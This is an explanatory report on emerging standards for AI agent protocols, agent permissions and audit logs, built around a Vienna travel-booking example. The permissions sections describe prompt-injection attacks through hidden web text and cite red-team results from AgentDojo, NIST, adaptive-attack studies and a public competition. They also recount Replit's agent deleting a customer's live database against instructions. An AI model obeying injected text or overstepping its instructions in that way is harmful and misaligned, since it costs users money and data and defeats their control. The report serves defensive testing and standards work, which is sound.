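The proponents, from Cisco, Huawei, Alibaba, Nokia and China Mobile among others, were worried about fragmentation. MCP, A2A and other systems each handle sessions and context differently, so an agent that uses several of them needs custom code to connect them. Suhas Nandakumar, speaking as an implementer, described dozens of agent frameworks with their own transports and no standard message format. He also mentioned security gaps from keys that any program in the same environment can use.

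Weiqiang Cheng thought the IETF needed a group to keep pace with outside communities. If the IETF waits until the products are settled, it may only be able to approve what they already do, including their flaws. Jonathan Rosenberg saw MCP's difficulty with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was necessary.

MCP's developers had reached a different conclusion. Maxwell Gerber pointed out in the chat that the next version of MCP would remove protocol-level sessions, and the version dated five days after the meeting removed them. Thomas McCarthy-Howe replied that this didn't matter for a separate session layer. He is right about a long voice conversation with several agents, where somebody has to keep the audio, text and tool calls together, but not about a simple job like the Vienna cancellation.

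#### The case for waiting

Stephen Farrell made the strongest argument for waiting, that agents at several companies would have to pass complicated authorization information to one another and no proof of concept had shown they could do it safely. He suggested that the IETF let others build one and then decide which gaps to fill. He also doubted that the world would pay attention to the group's work.

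Others questioned the need. Grace Rachmany said what the proponents called fragmentation could also be early experimentation, and later asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. Richard Barnes thought managing context looked like a problem for applications, and noted that long-established protocols such as HTTP and SSH have no way to pause and resume a job. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier framework document that arguably nobody had deployed, though he thought one or two building blocks would still be worth having.

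Santosh Pallagatti asked why the people behind MCP and A2A, which already manage context at scale, would rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer. This was the most practical objection, because the standard would depend on their adopting it. There were some signs of interest, as Dapeng Liu reported that someone from MCP had proposed a change to the charter, and the meeting request included a promise of regular contact with the open-source projects, but neither is a commitment to use the standard.

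#### A smaller proposal

Ted Hardie suggested dropping the idea of a session layer and working on how context moves between several parties, across company boundaries and between text, audio and video. Brian Trammell wanted to go further and find the smallest set of functions that agents need and existing protocols lack.

Parisa Foroughi mentioned that A2A already has a context identifier, which agents share while working towards the same goal. Trammell replied that the IETF group could define what such an identifier means, and A2A and other protocols could then use it. In the Vienna case, the booking tool, the hotel's agent and the payment service would all attach the same identifier to their messages, so someone investigating the refund could find the trip's messages.

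This narrower proposal answers much of the case for waiting. Two teams could add the identifier to existing A2A software in a few weeks and test whether it stays intact as it passes through three companies. If it fails, little is lost. The full session layer would take far longer to test, and Farrell's demand for a proof of concept is most convincing for the hardest part, passing authority safely from one agent to another.

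None of these proposals would determine what a model does with a tool description. The draft charter excluded agent behaviour, decision-making, planning and efforts to prevent hallucinations. It did allow the protocol to include a request for user confirmation, which could stop an app from cancelling the Vienna flight. Altanai Bisht objected to leaving out behavioural security altogether and wanted the protocol to at least provide signals that help applications detect misuse.

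### After the July meeting

At the end of the session, the area director, Charles Eckel, promised a new mailing list where the chairs were to continue revising the charter. In August, participants published a new version of the main requirements draft, *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Sarker and Yao, 2026). It derives requirements for sessions, discovery, security and identity from use cases, so it is broader than the narrow version that Trammell proposed.

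In November, the agenda for the IETF session on agent audits listed agentproto as related work alongside established groups such as OAuth. That shows the effort was still active, but being listed doesn't mean it has a charter. The number of drafts is also a poor measure of progress. A July list of related documents in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* has 12 entries, but two are versions of the same proposal to run MCP over a new transport protocol.

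Work on finding agents has a more definite plan. The IESG asked for comments by 31 August on a charter for a group called DAWN, which would specify how a client discovers an agent and learns which protocols it supports. According to IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the group would build on existing IETF protocols where possible and would not cover stable identifiers for agents or most methods of evaluating trust. A client could therefore use DAWN's specification to find a hotel's agent without learning whether the hotel is honest.

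The draft charter doesn't require any implementations, and its milestones are all documents. The protocol specification is due at the IESG in December 2027. If MCP keeps changing at the rate of its first two years, it will have had about three more versions by then.

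## Which maturity criteria carry over to agent permissions?

A tool protocol determines how the Vienna agent sends a booking, while a permission determines whether the booking may go ahead. Testers can check precisely whether software applies a stated permission correctly. They need other methods to check whether the permission matches what the traveller wanted and whether the agent uses it for the traveller's benefit.

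### How a permission reaches an agent

Most proposals build on OAuth. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe how it would work for agents. For the Vienna trip, the steps are:

1. The agent sends the traveller's browser to an authorization server, which issues permissions for the booking tool.
2. The traveller logs in there and approves the access, so the agent never sees the password.
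3. The server returns a one-time code through the browser.
4. The agent sends the code back with proof of its own identity and receives a token.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the booking tool checks it.

The token typically identifies the agent, the traveller, the tool and the scope. A scope is often a label such as "bookings.write", which can't express a 600-euro limit. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces the label with structured data, such as the permitted action, the currency and the maximum amount.

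Kasselman and colleagues require developers to keep the token away from the AI model. The agent's ordinary software stores the token and attaches it to requests. Hidden text on a hotel's page therefore can't make the model reveal the token, but it can still make the model request a bad booking, and the software will attach the token to that request.

### Passing a permission on

The traveller's agent may need help from other agents or from companies with their own authorization servers. In a token exchange, an agent gives a server its token and receives another with a narrower purpose. Inside one company, the new token can be a transaction token, which covers a single booking and doesn't work if someone changes the amount.

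An agent can use identity chaining when it sends a request to another company, such as a hotel. DeCock (2026) explains in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* that the agent's own server issues a short-lived signed grant, which the hotel's server checks before issuing its own token. The hotel then knows who originally authorised the request and what they allowed.

Rights should narrow at each step. This is easy to check for a list of actions, because every action on the helper's list must also be on the original list. It is harder for money. If the traveller's agent gives a flight agent and a hotel agent a limit of 600 euros each, neither helper has more than the original limit, but together they can spend 1,200. If the traveller's limit is B, the agent has already spent s, and the helpers receive limits b₁ to bₙ, the rule has to be

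b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B − s.

Somebody must track that sum across all the companies. A draft by Kumar (2026) covers delegation with narrowing rights but leaves "budget ledgers" to other specifications, so software could conform to the draft and still let two helpers spend the same 600 euros.

According to the IETF minutes, Justin Richer told the July meeting on agent protocols that narrowing often expands rights within a limited scope. For example, the hotel's agent may need to change the hotel's room calendar, which the traveller could never do. A test that accepted only shorter lists of permissions would reject this legitimate delegation.

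#### Taking a permission back

Suppose the traveller abandons the trip and withdraws the permission. If the booking tool checks tokens by itself, the old token works until it expires. With a ten-minute token and one booking a minute, the agent could make about ten more bookings. The tool could instead check each request with the authorization server, but that is slower and fails when the server is down.

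The server could also notify the tool. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines eight kinds of notice, including one for the end of a session. DeCock writes that the profile leaves developers a great many choices, which a stricter profile would reduce. The stricter profile is under public review until September.

Kasselman and colleagues require recipients of a notice to enforce it "without undue delay". A conformance test needs a time limit, such as 30 seconds, because two teams could reasonably disagree about what counts as undue delay.

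### The proposals and their stage

DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the IETF's OAuth group. The group's revised charter, *Web Authorization Protocol* (IETF, 2026), now includes "complex delegation", meaning authorization for agents that act for users, including across several organisations.

The main disagreement is over whether agents need a new protocol. A draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, combines existing standards. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by people behind that draft, describes the problem as an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. But the draft leaves out of scope one of the hardest steps, which is turning "book me a trip to Vienna for under 600 euros" into specific permissions.

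*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also combines OAuth extensions and includes evidence of the user's consent. Aaron Parecki co-wrote both drafts, so their authors probably disagree less than you would expect from the number of drafts.

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, proposes a new protocol in *AAuth Protocol* (2026). He argues that an OAuth client has no identity of its own, because each authorization server gives it a different identifier. This is awkward for an agent contacting a hotel for the first time. AAuth gives every agent its own cryptographic identity, and a "person server" represents the user. The hotel's booking tool also signs a statement of what the agent is asking for.

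Hardt says a policy engine can decide whether an agent has permission to read some data, but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip, because that depends on context. AAuth therefore describes the user's "mission" in ordinary language, and the person server passes it to a human or an automated supervisor. Hardt doubts that companies can agree on a machine-readable vocabulary for such judgments, and points to earlier attempts that were not widely adopted.

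He is probably right that a list of permissions can't capture a whole mission, but OAuth may not need replacing, because a person server could supervise missions and still issue OAuth tokens. The OAuth proposals also start with better evidence, since researchers have formally analysed OAuth and companies have used it for years. That evidence applies more to OAuth's existing parts than to the new ways of combining them. Identity chaining, for instance, builds on RFC 7523, whose unclear audience field took 20 months to repair.

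AAuth has much less evidence behind it. Hardt lists four implementations, all "exploratory". One comes from Hardt's company and two from the same developer, and none of the entries mentions missions. The draft dated 25 September renamed an endpoint and changed which tokens the parties exchange, so software written for earlier versions may no longer conform.

*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) addresses a different case, in which an agent deals with people by phone or text message and can't send them to a login page. The agent would collect personal details in conversation and use them to obtain a token. The draft expired in April 2026.

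NIST is considering a demonstration project instead of a new protocol. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST plans to produce a practice guide based on commercially available products. The first phase would cover agents inside enterprises but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it would give a hotel little help with an unfamiliar traveller's agent.

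| Proposal | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identity chaining | Approved by the IESG in the summer, on its way to Proposed Standard |
| Transaction tokens | OAuth group document, due at the IESG in December |
| Drafts by Kasselman and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Kumar | Individual drafts with no formal IETF standing |
| AAuth (Hardt) | Individual draft, version 11 |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Expired |
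| NIST project | Still only a possibility; NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page was asking for comments in November |

The charter of a related IETF group, *Web Bot Auth*, covers how automated clients can prove to websites which company operates them. It excludes authentication of the end user, so a hotel could learn who runs an agent without learning whether the traveller approved the booking.

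### Do two engines make the same decision?

A policy engine is software that decides whether a rule allows a request. It should give the same answer whenever it receives the same rule, request and facts. Testers can therefore send the same thousands of requests to two engines and compare their decisions.

XACML, an earlier standard language for access rules, made this possible. OASIS, an industry standards body, approved its first version in 2003. Each of its conformance tests consists of a policy, a request and the expected answer. In 2008, Nuo Li, JeeHyun Hwang and Tao Xie compared several XACML engines on the same requests and treated any engine that disagreed with the majority as suspect. However, Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that the majority can be wrong.

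XACML also shows why testers need to check what a tool does with an engine's answer, as well as the answer itself. An engine can return "permit", "deny", "not applicable" or "indeterminate", and the standard lets products differ in how they handle the last two. If no rule mentions car hire, two engines can both correctly return "not applicable", and one booking tool can then refuse the car while another books it.

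#### How Amazon checked Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. A Cedar engine allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers wrote the core of the language twice, once as a readable model in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and once as fast production software in Rust. The model has about 1,700 lines of code and the production software about 15,700, partly because it includes components that the developers didn't model.

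They proved general facts about the model, for example that a "forbid" rule always wins and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. They then generated random rules, data and requests, ran both versions on them and compared the results. The tests run for six hours a day on each target and usually cover millions of inputs.

While working on the proofs, the developers found four bugs in the validator, which checks rules for type errors before anyone uses them. One of these bugs could make the validator run forever. Random testing found 21 more. Ten came from comparing the production software with the model, and 11 from checking general properties, such as whether Cedar can write out a rule and read it back unchanged.

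The two versions disagreed, for instance, about the length of a piece of text, because one counted bytes and the other counted characters. The developers eventually removed the feature because it confused users. In another case, the model wrongly rejected a valid internet address. A disagreement therefore shows that something needs attention, but people still have to decide which version is right.

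Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. In one, the production software mishandled the "in" operation, which checks whether a user belongs to a group, and the tests never produced an input that exposed the error. Others involved badly formed rules, which the test generator couldn't create. The developers found that 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were simply "true" or "false", so many of the millions of tests checked very little. A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

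Random tests can also miss a mistake at the edge of a limit. Suppose one engine allows totals of at most 600 euros and another allows only totals below 600. They disagree only at exactly 600.00. If testers choose random totals between 0 and 1,000 euros, to the cent, each test has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the difference. They would need about 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding it, but they could also find it by testing just 599.99, 600.00 and 600.01.

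Automated analysis can also confirm that a rewritten set of Cedar rules allows exactly the same requests as the old one (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). A travel company could use this to tidy up its rules without accidentally giving agents new rights, though the analysis can't show that the old rules were what travellers wanted.

This is strong evidence that Cedar's engine follows its model, but weaker evidence that the specification is clear, because the same project produced both the engine and the model. Before standardizing a permission language, a standards body should ask an outside team to write another engine from the specification's text and run the same comparison.

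### A test table for the Vienna trip

Suppose the permission reads: "The agent may book and cancel flights and hotels for this trip. The total price, including taxes, of the bookings that still stand must not exceed 600 euros." The agent has already booked the flight for 340 euros.

| New request | Situation | Expected decision | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, 260 euros | Only the flight stands | Allow | A total exactly at the limit |
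| Hotel, 260.01 euros | Only the flight stands | Deny | A total one cent over the limit |
| Hotel, 200 euros | The agent cancelled a 220-euro hotel and received a full refund | Allow | Whether a refund restores the allowance |
| Train, 30 euros | Only the flight stands | Deny | A purchase that the permission doesn't mention |
| Hotel, 200 euros | The current total is missing from the request | Deny | Missing facts |
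| Hotel, 200 euros | The traveller has withdrawn the permission | Deny | Revocation |
| Two hotels, 200 euros each | Two helpers send their requests at the same moment | Allow only one | A shared running total |
| Hotel, 250 euros | Hidden text steered the agent away from an equally good room for 150 euros | Allow | Nothing that the engine can detect |

The test with the missing total can fail even if the engine works correctly, because Cedar ignores any rule it can't evaluate. Suppose the company permits all hotel bookings and adds a rule forbidding totals above 600 euros. If the total is missing, Cedar ignores the "forbid" rule and allows the booking. If the company instead permits bookings only when the total is at most 600 euros, and the total is missing, Cedar ignores the "permit" rule and refuses the booking. Cedar's validator can catch the risky version if the developer uses it and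 the requests have the expected form.

The two simultaneous bookings test the whole system. If each engine receives 340 euros as the current total, each will calculate 540 and allow its booking, although the two bookings together bring the real total to 740. Both engines follow the rule and produce the same result, but their input is outdated.

In the last case, every engine should allow the booking because the total is 590 euros. The traveller still pays 100 euros too much, and adding more engines or requests to the comparison wouldn't reveal the problem.

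### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described an early version of this problem in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it recorded usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it worked for two parties and used one party's authority to carry out the other's request.

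Hardy's solution was to pass the authority along with the request. The user would give the compiler a file reference that included permission to write to that file. The user couldn't provide such a reference for the billing file, and the compiler wouldn't use its own authority by mistake. AAuth's signed statements similarly stop an attacker from substituting a different tool while the agent is obtaining authorization.

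That solution doesn't prevent the overpriced hotel booking. The agent uses the traveller's authority to buy the right kind of thing through the right tool, but it chooses the room for the wrong reason. An AI model may also treat any text it reads as an instruction, while Hardy's compiler took instructions only through defined inputs.

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, gives an idea of how often narrow permissions would fail to stop an attack. It contains 629 security tests in settings such as travel, banking and email. One defence reduced the attack success rate to 7.5% by having the agent choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text, and blocking all the others. But in 17% of the tests, the tools the user's task required were also enough to carry out the attack. A better model might resist more of these attacks, but the 17% depends only on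 the tasks and tools.

Results like the 7.5% also depend on how hard the attackers try. In January 2025, a NIST institute used AgentDojo to test an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New attacks designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. In another test, trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is now old, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current agents, but they show that a test with familiar attacks can greatly understate how often attacks succeed.

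Agents can also act against their users' wishes when no attacker is involved. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it not to make changes. The agent had technical permission to delete the database, and the restriction existed only in its instructions.

#### Would asking the traveller help?

One early OAuth draft, which DeCock calls the Transaction Authorization Challenge, would let a tool require human approval for a particular action. For example, when an agent tries to transfer $5,000, the bank signs an exact description of the transfer, so the agent can't misrepresent it to the user. The authorization server sends that description to the right person for approval, and the agent then receives a token for that transfer only.

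This would stop many unauthorised payments but would be less useful for the Vienna hotel, where the traveller would see an accurate request for 250 euros and might approve it without knowing about the cheaper room. Frequent requests would also cause prompt fatigue. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, compares this fatigue to attacks that flood people with login prompts until they approve one. A trial of human approval should therefore include some bad requests and measure how many the users reject.

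### Testing with a hostile agent

Reviewers can still test a permission exactly against an agent that misuses it. They assume an attacker fully controls the agent's choices, then calculate the most the traveller could lose while every engine follows the rules. The result doesn't depend on the agent's AI model, so it remains valid when the company replaces the model.

Under the Vienna permission, a compromised agent can cost the traveller more than 600 euros, because cancelled bookings no longer count toward the total. Suppose a dishonest hotel charges 250 euros and refunds nothing after a cancellation. The agent books a room there and cancels it, so the total falls back to 340 euros and the agent can book again. Each round costs the traveller another 250 euros, and the permission doesn't limit the number of rounds.

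All the engines could pass the test table and still allow this. The rule needs to limit payments minus refunds actually received. After the first cancellation, the total would remain at 590 euros, and the tool would refuse another 250-euro booking. The traveller could lose at most 600 euros, the limit the permission seemed to set. Reviewers could compare other designs in the same way, for example by calculating how much a separate limit on hotels would reduce the loss.

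This calculation belongs in the review of the specification. How often hidden text misleads an agent depends on the product, and testers have to measure it with repeated attacks. A permission format can't guarantee a low rate, so a standards body shouldn't reject a good format because one company's agent is easily misled. It should, however, reject claims that the format prevents prompt injection.

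### Which criteria need an adversarial test?

Several criteria carry over to agent permissions unchanged:

- Independent implementations remain good evidence of a clear text, particularly if testers compare decisions on boundary cases, refunds and missing facts as well as random requests.
- Formal analysis can check whether an attacker can steal, forge or redirect a token, including when it passes through several companies.
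- Deployment can show how quickly revocation works and whether tools really refuse forbidden requests.

A security review should also include the worst-case calculation with a hostile agent, and a field trial should also include hidden instructions and dishonest sellers. Months of ordinary bookings are weak evidence of how a specification would perform under these conditions.

Anyone with the specification and a policy engine could do the worst-case calculation, including researchers who already analyse OAuth. The OpenID Foundation has paid for outside analysis of its protocols before, so there is a precedent for funding this work. Trials with hostile text need access to real agents, whose makers have a commercial interest in good results, so government institutes are better placed to run the trials. NIST has already done similar tests, and its proposed demonstration project would build working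 systems that testers could attack.

Public competitions are another option. In 2025, the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute organised one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but reporting only the success rate per attempt can make an agent look much safer than it is.

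The attackers should also know how the defence works. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

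## Which maturity criteria carry over to audit logs?

Permissions won't stop every mistake or attack, and when one gets through, the people involved need a log of what happened. Interoperability tests can show that a log format is clear, and formal analysis can show that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed, but neither shows that the log contains what an investigator will need.

### What a useful log must have

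In the Vienna refund dispute, the log would need five properties. A format can help with all of them but can't fully guarantee any.

| Property | In the Vienna dispute | What a format can do |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The log includes the cancellation and whoever accepted the fee | Require an entry for each kind of event, though it can't make anyone write one |
| Integrity | Nobody changed or removed an entry later | Make changes detectable, if an outsider holds an earlier fingerprint of the log |
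| One version for everybody | The hotel and the traveller see the same entries | Make a second version provable, once two readers compare what they received |
| Attribution | The entries lead to a person or company that has to answer for the action | Require an identifier, though not a responsible party behind it |
| Meaning | An outsider can tell what the traveller asked for and what the agent did about it | Require a field for the instruction, though not that its contents are true or sufficient |

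Protecting a log's integrity and keeping it to one version rely mostly on cryptography. The other three criteria depend mainly on who writes the log and what they choose to put in it.

### How Certificate Transparency works

The best precedent is Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority, usually a company, has vouched for the site's cryptographic key. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Google had no list of issued certificates that it could check for the false one.

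Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed logs that anyone can read and check:

1. The certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log.
2. The log's operator immediately returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
3. The website sends the timestamp to the browser with the certificate. The browser rejects a certificate that has none.
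4. Monitors download every new entry and look for certificates that a domain's owner didn't order.

Readers don't have to trust the operator, because the log is a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the fingerprints of all the entries into one. Let H be the hash function that makes the fingerprints. Four entries from the Vienna trip could be the permission (d0), the flight booking (d1), the hotel booking (d2) and the hotel cancellation (d3). The operator calculates

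L0 = H(d0), L1 = H(d1), L2 = H(d2), L3 = H(d3),

N01 = H(L0, L1), N23 = H(L2, L3),

R4 = H(N01, N23).

The real system also adds one prefix to entries and another to pairs, so that nobody can pass off one as the other. The operator signs R4, the root of the tree.

The hotel may want to check that its booking, d2, is in the log. The operator sends it an inclusion proof, made up of L3 and N01. The hotel calculates L2 from its own copy of the booking, combines L2 with L3 to get N23, and then combines N01 with N23. If the result is R4, the booking is in the tree, and the hotel has learned nothing readable about the other entries. A proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes.

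The traveller may have kept the root from before the cancellation, R3 = H(N01, L2). To show that the old entries are unchanged, the operator sends a consistency proof, here N01, L2 and L3. The traveller recalculates R3 from N01 and L2, then R4 from all three. If the operator had changed the hotel's price from 220 to 280 euros, L2 would be different, and no proof could match both roots unless somebody had broken the hash function.

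A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show one to browsers and the other to monitors. Each tree would pass every check on its own. Two conflicting roots signed by the operator are proof of misconduct, so Laurie and colleagues expected readers to "gossip", or exchange signed roots. They left the gossip protocol to a later document, which the IETF never finished. Chrome instead requires timestamps from logs with different operators, so at least two operators would have to cheat.

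### Browsers made the logs complete

The IETF published the 2013 specification as Experimental, a category outside the standards track. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and colleagues, 2015), a draft of the second version, was intended as a standard. The IETF published that version as Experimental too, in November 2021, under the title *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021). By then the first version was in use across most of the web. The most successful public audit log on the internet has therefore never been an IETF standard, and its Experimental label was a poor guide to its success.

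Certificate Transparency spread because browsers enforced it, and authorities couldn't have sold certificates that browsers rejected. Chrome required logging for the most expensive class of certificate from January 2015 and for all new certificates from the end of April 2018. Apple followed that October, and Firefox in 2025.

In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. This was the first major discovery from the logs, and the certificate belonged to the class that Chrome's early rule covered. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec's next count was 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then made Symantec log all its certificates. In January 2017, the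 researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper certificates in the logs, and by late 2018 Chrome had stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates altogether.

Logging doesn't help if nobody reads the entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare only learned of them in September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring had failed. Laurie and colleagues had made this limit clear in 2013 by leaving detection to domain owners and other interested readers.

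### An unlogged booking is still a booking

Certificate Transparency logs are complete because browsers reject unlogged certificates, which makes those certificates useless to whoever holds them. A hotel booking works even if it isn't logged, so an audit log could get the same completeness only if the booking tool rejected any request without a signed receipt from an outside log.

A booking tool has less reason to refuse an unlogged agent than a browser has to block a false certificate, because the refusal loses a sale, while a browser maker loses little by blocking. Payment companies may be better placed to insist on receipts, since they already handle disputes over charges and can decline a payment. But the receipts would cover purchases and not a cancellation that moves no money.

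Monitoring also carries over badly. A bank that sees a certificate for its own domain knows at once whether it ordered it, but a stranger who reads that an agent cancelled a hotel booking can't tell whether the traveller wanted that. Most travellers also wouldn't want a stranger reading it.

### Current work on agent logs

#### Receipts for any kind of statement

The IETF's work on supply-chain transparency, known as SCITT, extends the same idea from certificates to any signed statement. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a service that checks a statement against its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt that anyone with the service's public key can verify offline. The service doesn't need to understand the statement, which may even be encrypted. This makes the design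 flexible, but a false or nearly empty statement about an agent can get a valid receipt. Birkholz and colleagues accept that transparency doesn't stop dishonest issuers and aim to hold them accountable afterwards.

SCITT is the most mature of the efforts that agent logs could build on. Its architecture became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page shows that a specification for SCITT's programming interface is awaiting publication and that the IESG will consider a receipt format on 17 December. It also lists 39 related individual drafts. Fifteen have "agent" in the title and total 512 pages, including a two-page notice that one project has stopped. No working group has adopted any of these 15.

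#### Several recorders for one trip

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) begins with a case much like the Vienna trip. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight, and the request passes through the agents of a booking agency and an airline. The user gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled and has no way to tell which of the three agents was at fault.

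Their draft proposes four types of record:

- Interaction records contain what the user asked for, approved or refused.
- Action records describe each call at the point where it took effect.
- Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorization transition records show when a permission began, changed or ended.

The user's software, the agent and the booking service each record their own part, and a shared identifier links the records. If the agent's log contains "cancel hotel" but the airline's log contains a flight cancellation, an investigator can see that something is wrong. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want somebody other than the agent to keep the records, because an agent's log of its own behaviour is weak evidence for a third party.

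The shared identifier may be hard to keep intact. According to the IETF minutes, Brian Trammell noted in the chat at the July meeting on agent protocols that developers already pass such identifiers between the parts of one company's system, but that this doesn't work in open environments. Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. Their draft has no formal standing yet, and neither does *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), which supplies a possible format for the conversations.

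#### A log format in detail

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual draft, specifies 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's identifier, the type of action and the outcome. None is reserved for the person on whose behalf the agent acted. Each record after the first also contains a hash of the previous one, so if someone changes an old record, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next.

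The August version fixes a gap in the earlier one, which allowed software to write all its records after the event. A fully conforming log might therefore give no evidence that a policy check had stopped anything. Each record must now include a field showing whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action, and a denied decision must have a record written before the action. This is a clear improvement, but the software that writes the record also fills in that field. An outside timestamp would be better evidence that the record came first, but it is optional in the draft.

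#### Monitoring conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many companies use to monitor their software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only two fields in every record of a call to an agent, the kind of operation and the AI provider. Other fields depend on circumstances, and the instructions and messages that the model received are opt-in. This default is reasonable for engineers who want to find slow or failing calls without storing private conversations, but a conforming record may not show what the traveller asked for. The conventions are still in development. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release by 21 August.

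#### ISO/IEC 24970 and the EU AI Act

ISO and IEC are writing ISO/IEC 24970, a general standard for AI system logs. It covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage. A related European draft, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage.

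Both serve Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum contents, which includes when each use started and ended and who verified the result. The article doesn't require tamper-evident records, an independent recorder or an entry showing who authorized an action, so a log could satisfy it and still leave the refund dispute unresolved. A travel agent like the one in Vienna is probably not high-risk, in which case the requirement wouldn't apply to it.

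Readers should check legal requirements in the law itself. Sharif's draft says Article 12 imposes a duty to follow recognised standards, but that duty was in the European Commission's 2021 proposal and not in the final text.

### Well-formed logs without the decisive action

In the Vienna case, suppose the hotel asked for a 40-euro fee to cancel, and the travel app accepted the fee without asking the traveller. The app's log contains a cancellation request and a successful result, and the hotel's log contains a cancellation and a 40-euro payment. Both logs follow the format, each company's software can read the other's log, and every hash is correct. But neither log records the decision to accept the fee, which is what the dispute is about.

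The usual evidence of maturity would not reveal that an audit log omits the decision. Two independent implementations might both leave it out because the specification never required it. A conformance test checks only the records it receives, and formal analysis could prove that nobody altered those records even if the decision was never recorded.

Field deployment isn't much better, because people rarely read a log closely until something goes wrong. If one trip in 1,000 ends in a dispute, 3,000 recorded trips will include about three disputes that test the log.

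Hash chains can also give a false impression of completeness. IETF's *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), a draft on records of access to data, explains that a chain can reveal that a record was removed, but not that one was never created. An agent that reaches the data by another route therefore leaves no gap in the chain. The remaining chain also still verifies if somebody removes records from the end.

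An operator who controls the whole chain of log records can rebuild it without an unfavorable record in a fraction of a second. Emirdag (2026) therefore argues in *SCITT AI Agent Execution* that courts and insurers need evidence held by someone other than the operator.

*Disclosure Evidence* proposes comparing the chain with a count from the data source. If the booking tool counted 12 calls and the agent's log contains 11, one is missing from the log. But the same company often runs both systems and can suppress the source's count, as the IETF draft acknowledges. The comparison is much stronger evidence when the two counts come from companies that would be on opposite sides of a dispute.

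### A reconstruction test

A more direct test would be to stage incidents, give investigators only the logs, and ask them who authorized what. It could work like this:

1. A test team runs trips with several agents and booking tools and makes some of them go wrong. It keeps its own full recording of what happened.
2. Each product writes its logs in the usual way.
3. Investigators who built none of the products receive the logs and the specification. For each trip they state which action caused the loss, who authorized it, which permission covered it and which company has to answer for it. They may also answer that the logs don't show this.
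4. The test team compares the answers with its recording.

The incidents should include honest mistakes, such as a cancelled flight, and attacks, such as hidden text that leads the agent to an overpriced room. In some incidents, one company should delete a log entry or never write it. The set should also include trips on which the agent did exactly what the traveller asked and the traveller regretted it. Otherwise, investigators will learn to blame the agent every time.

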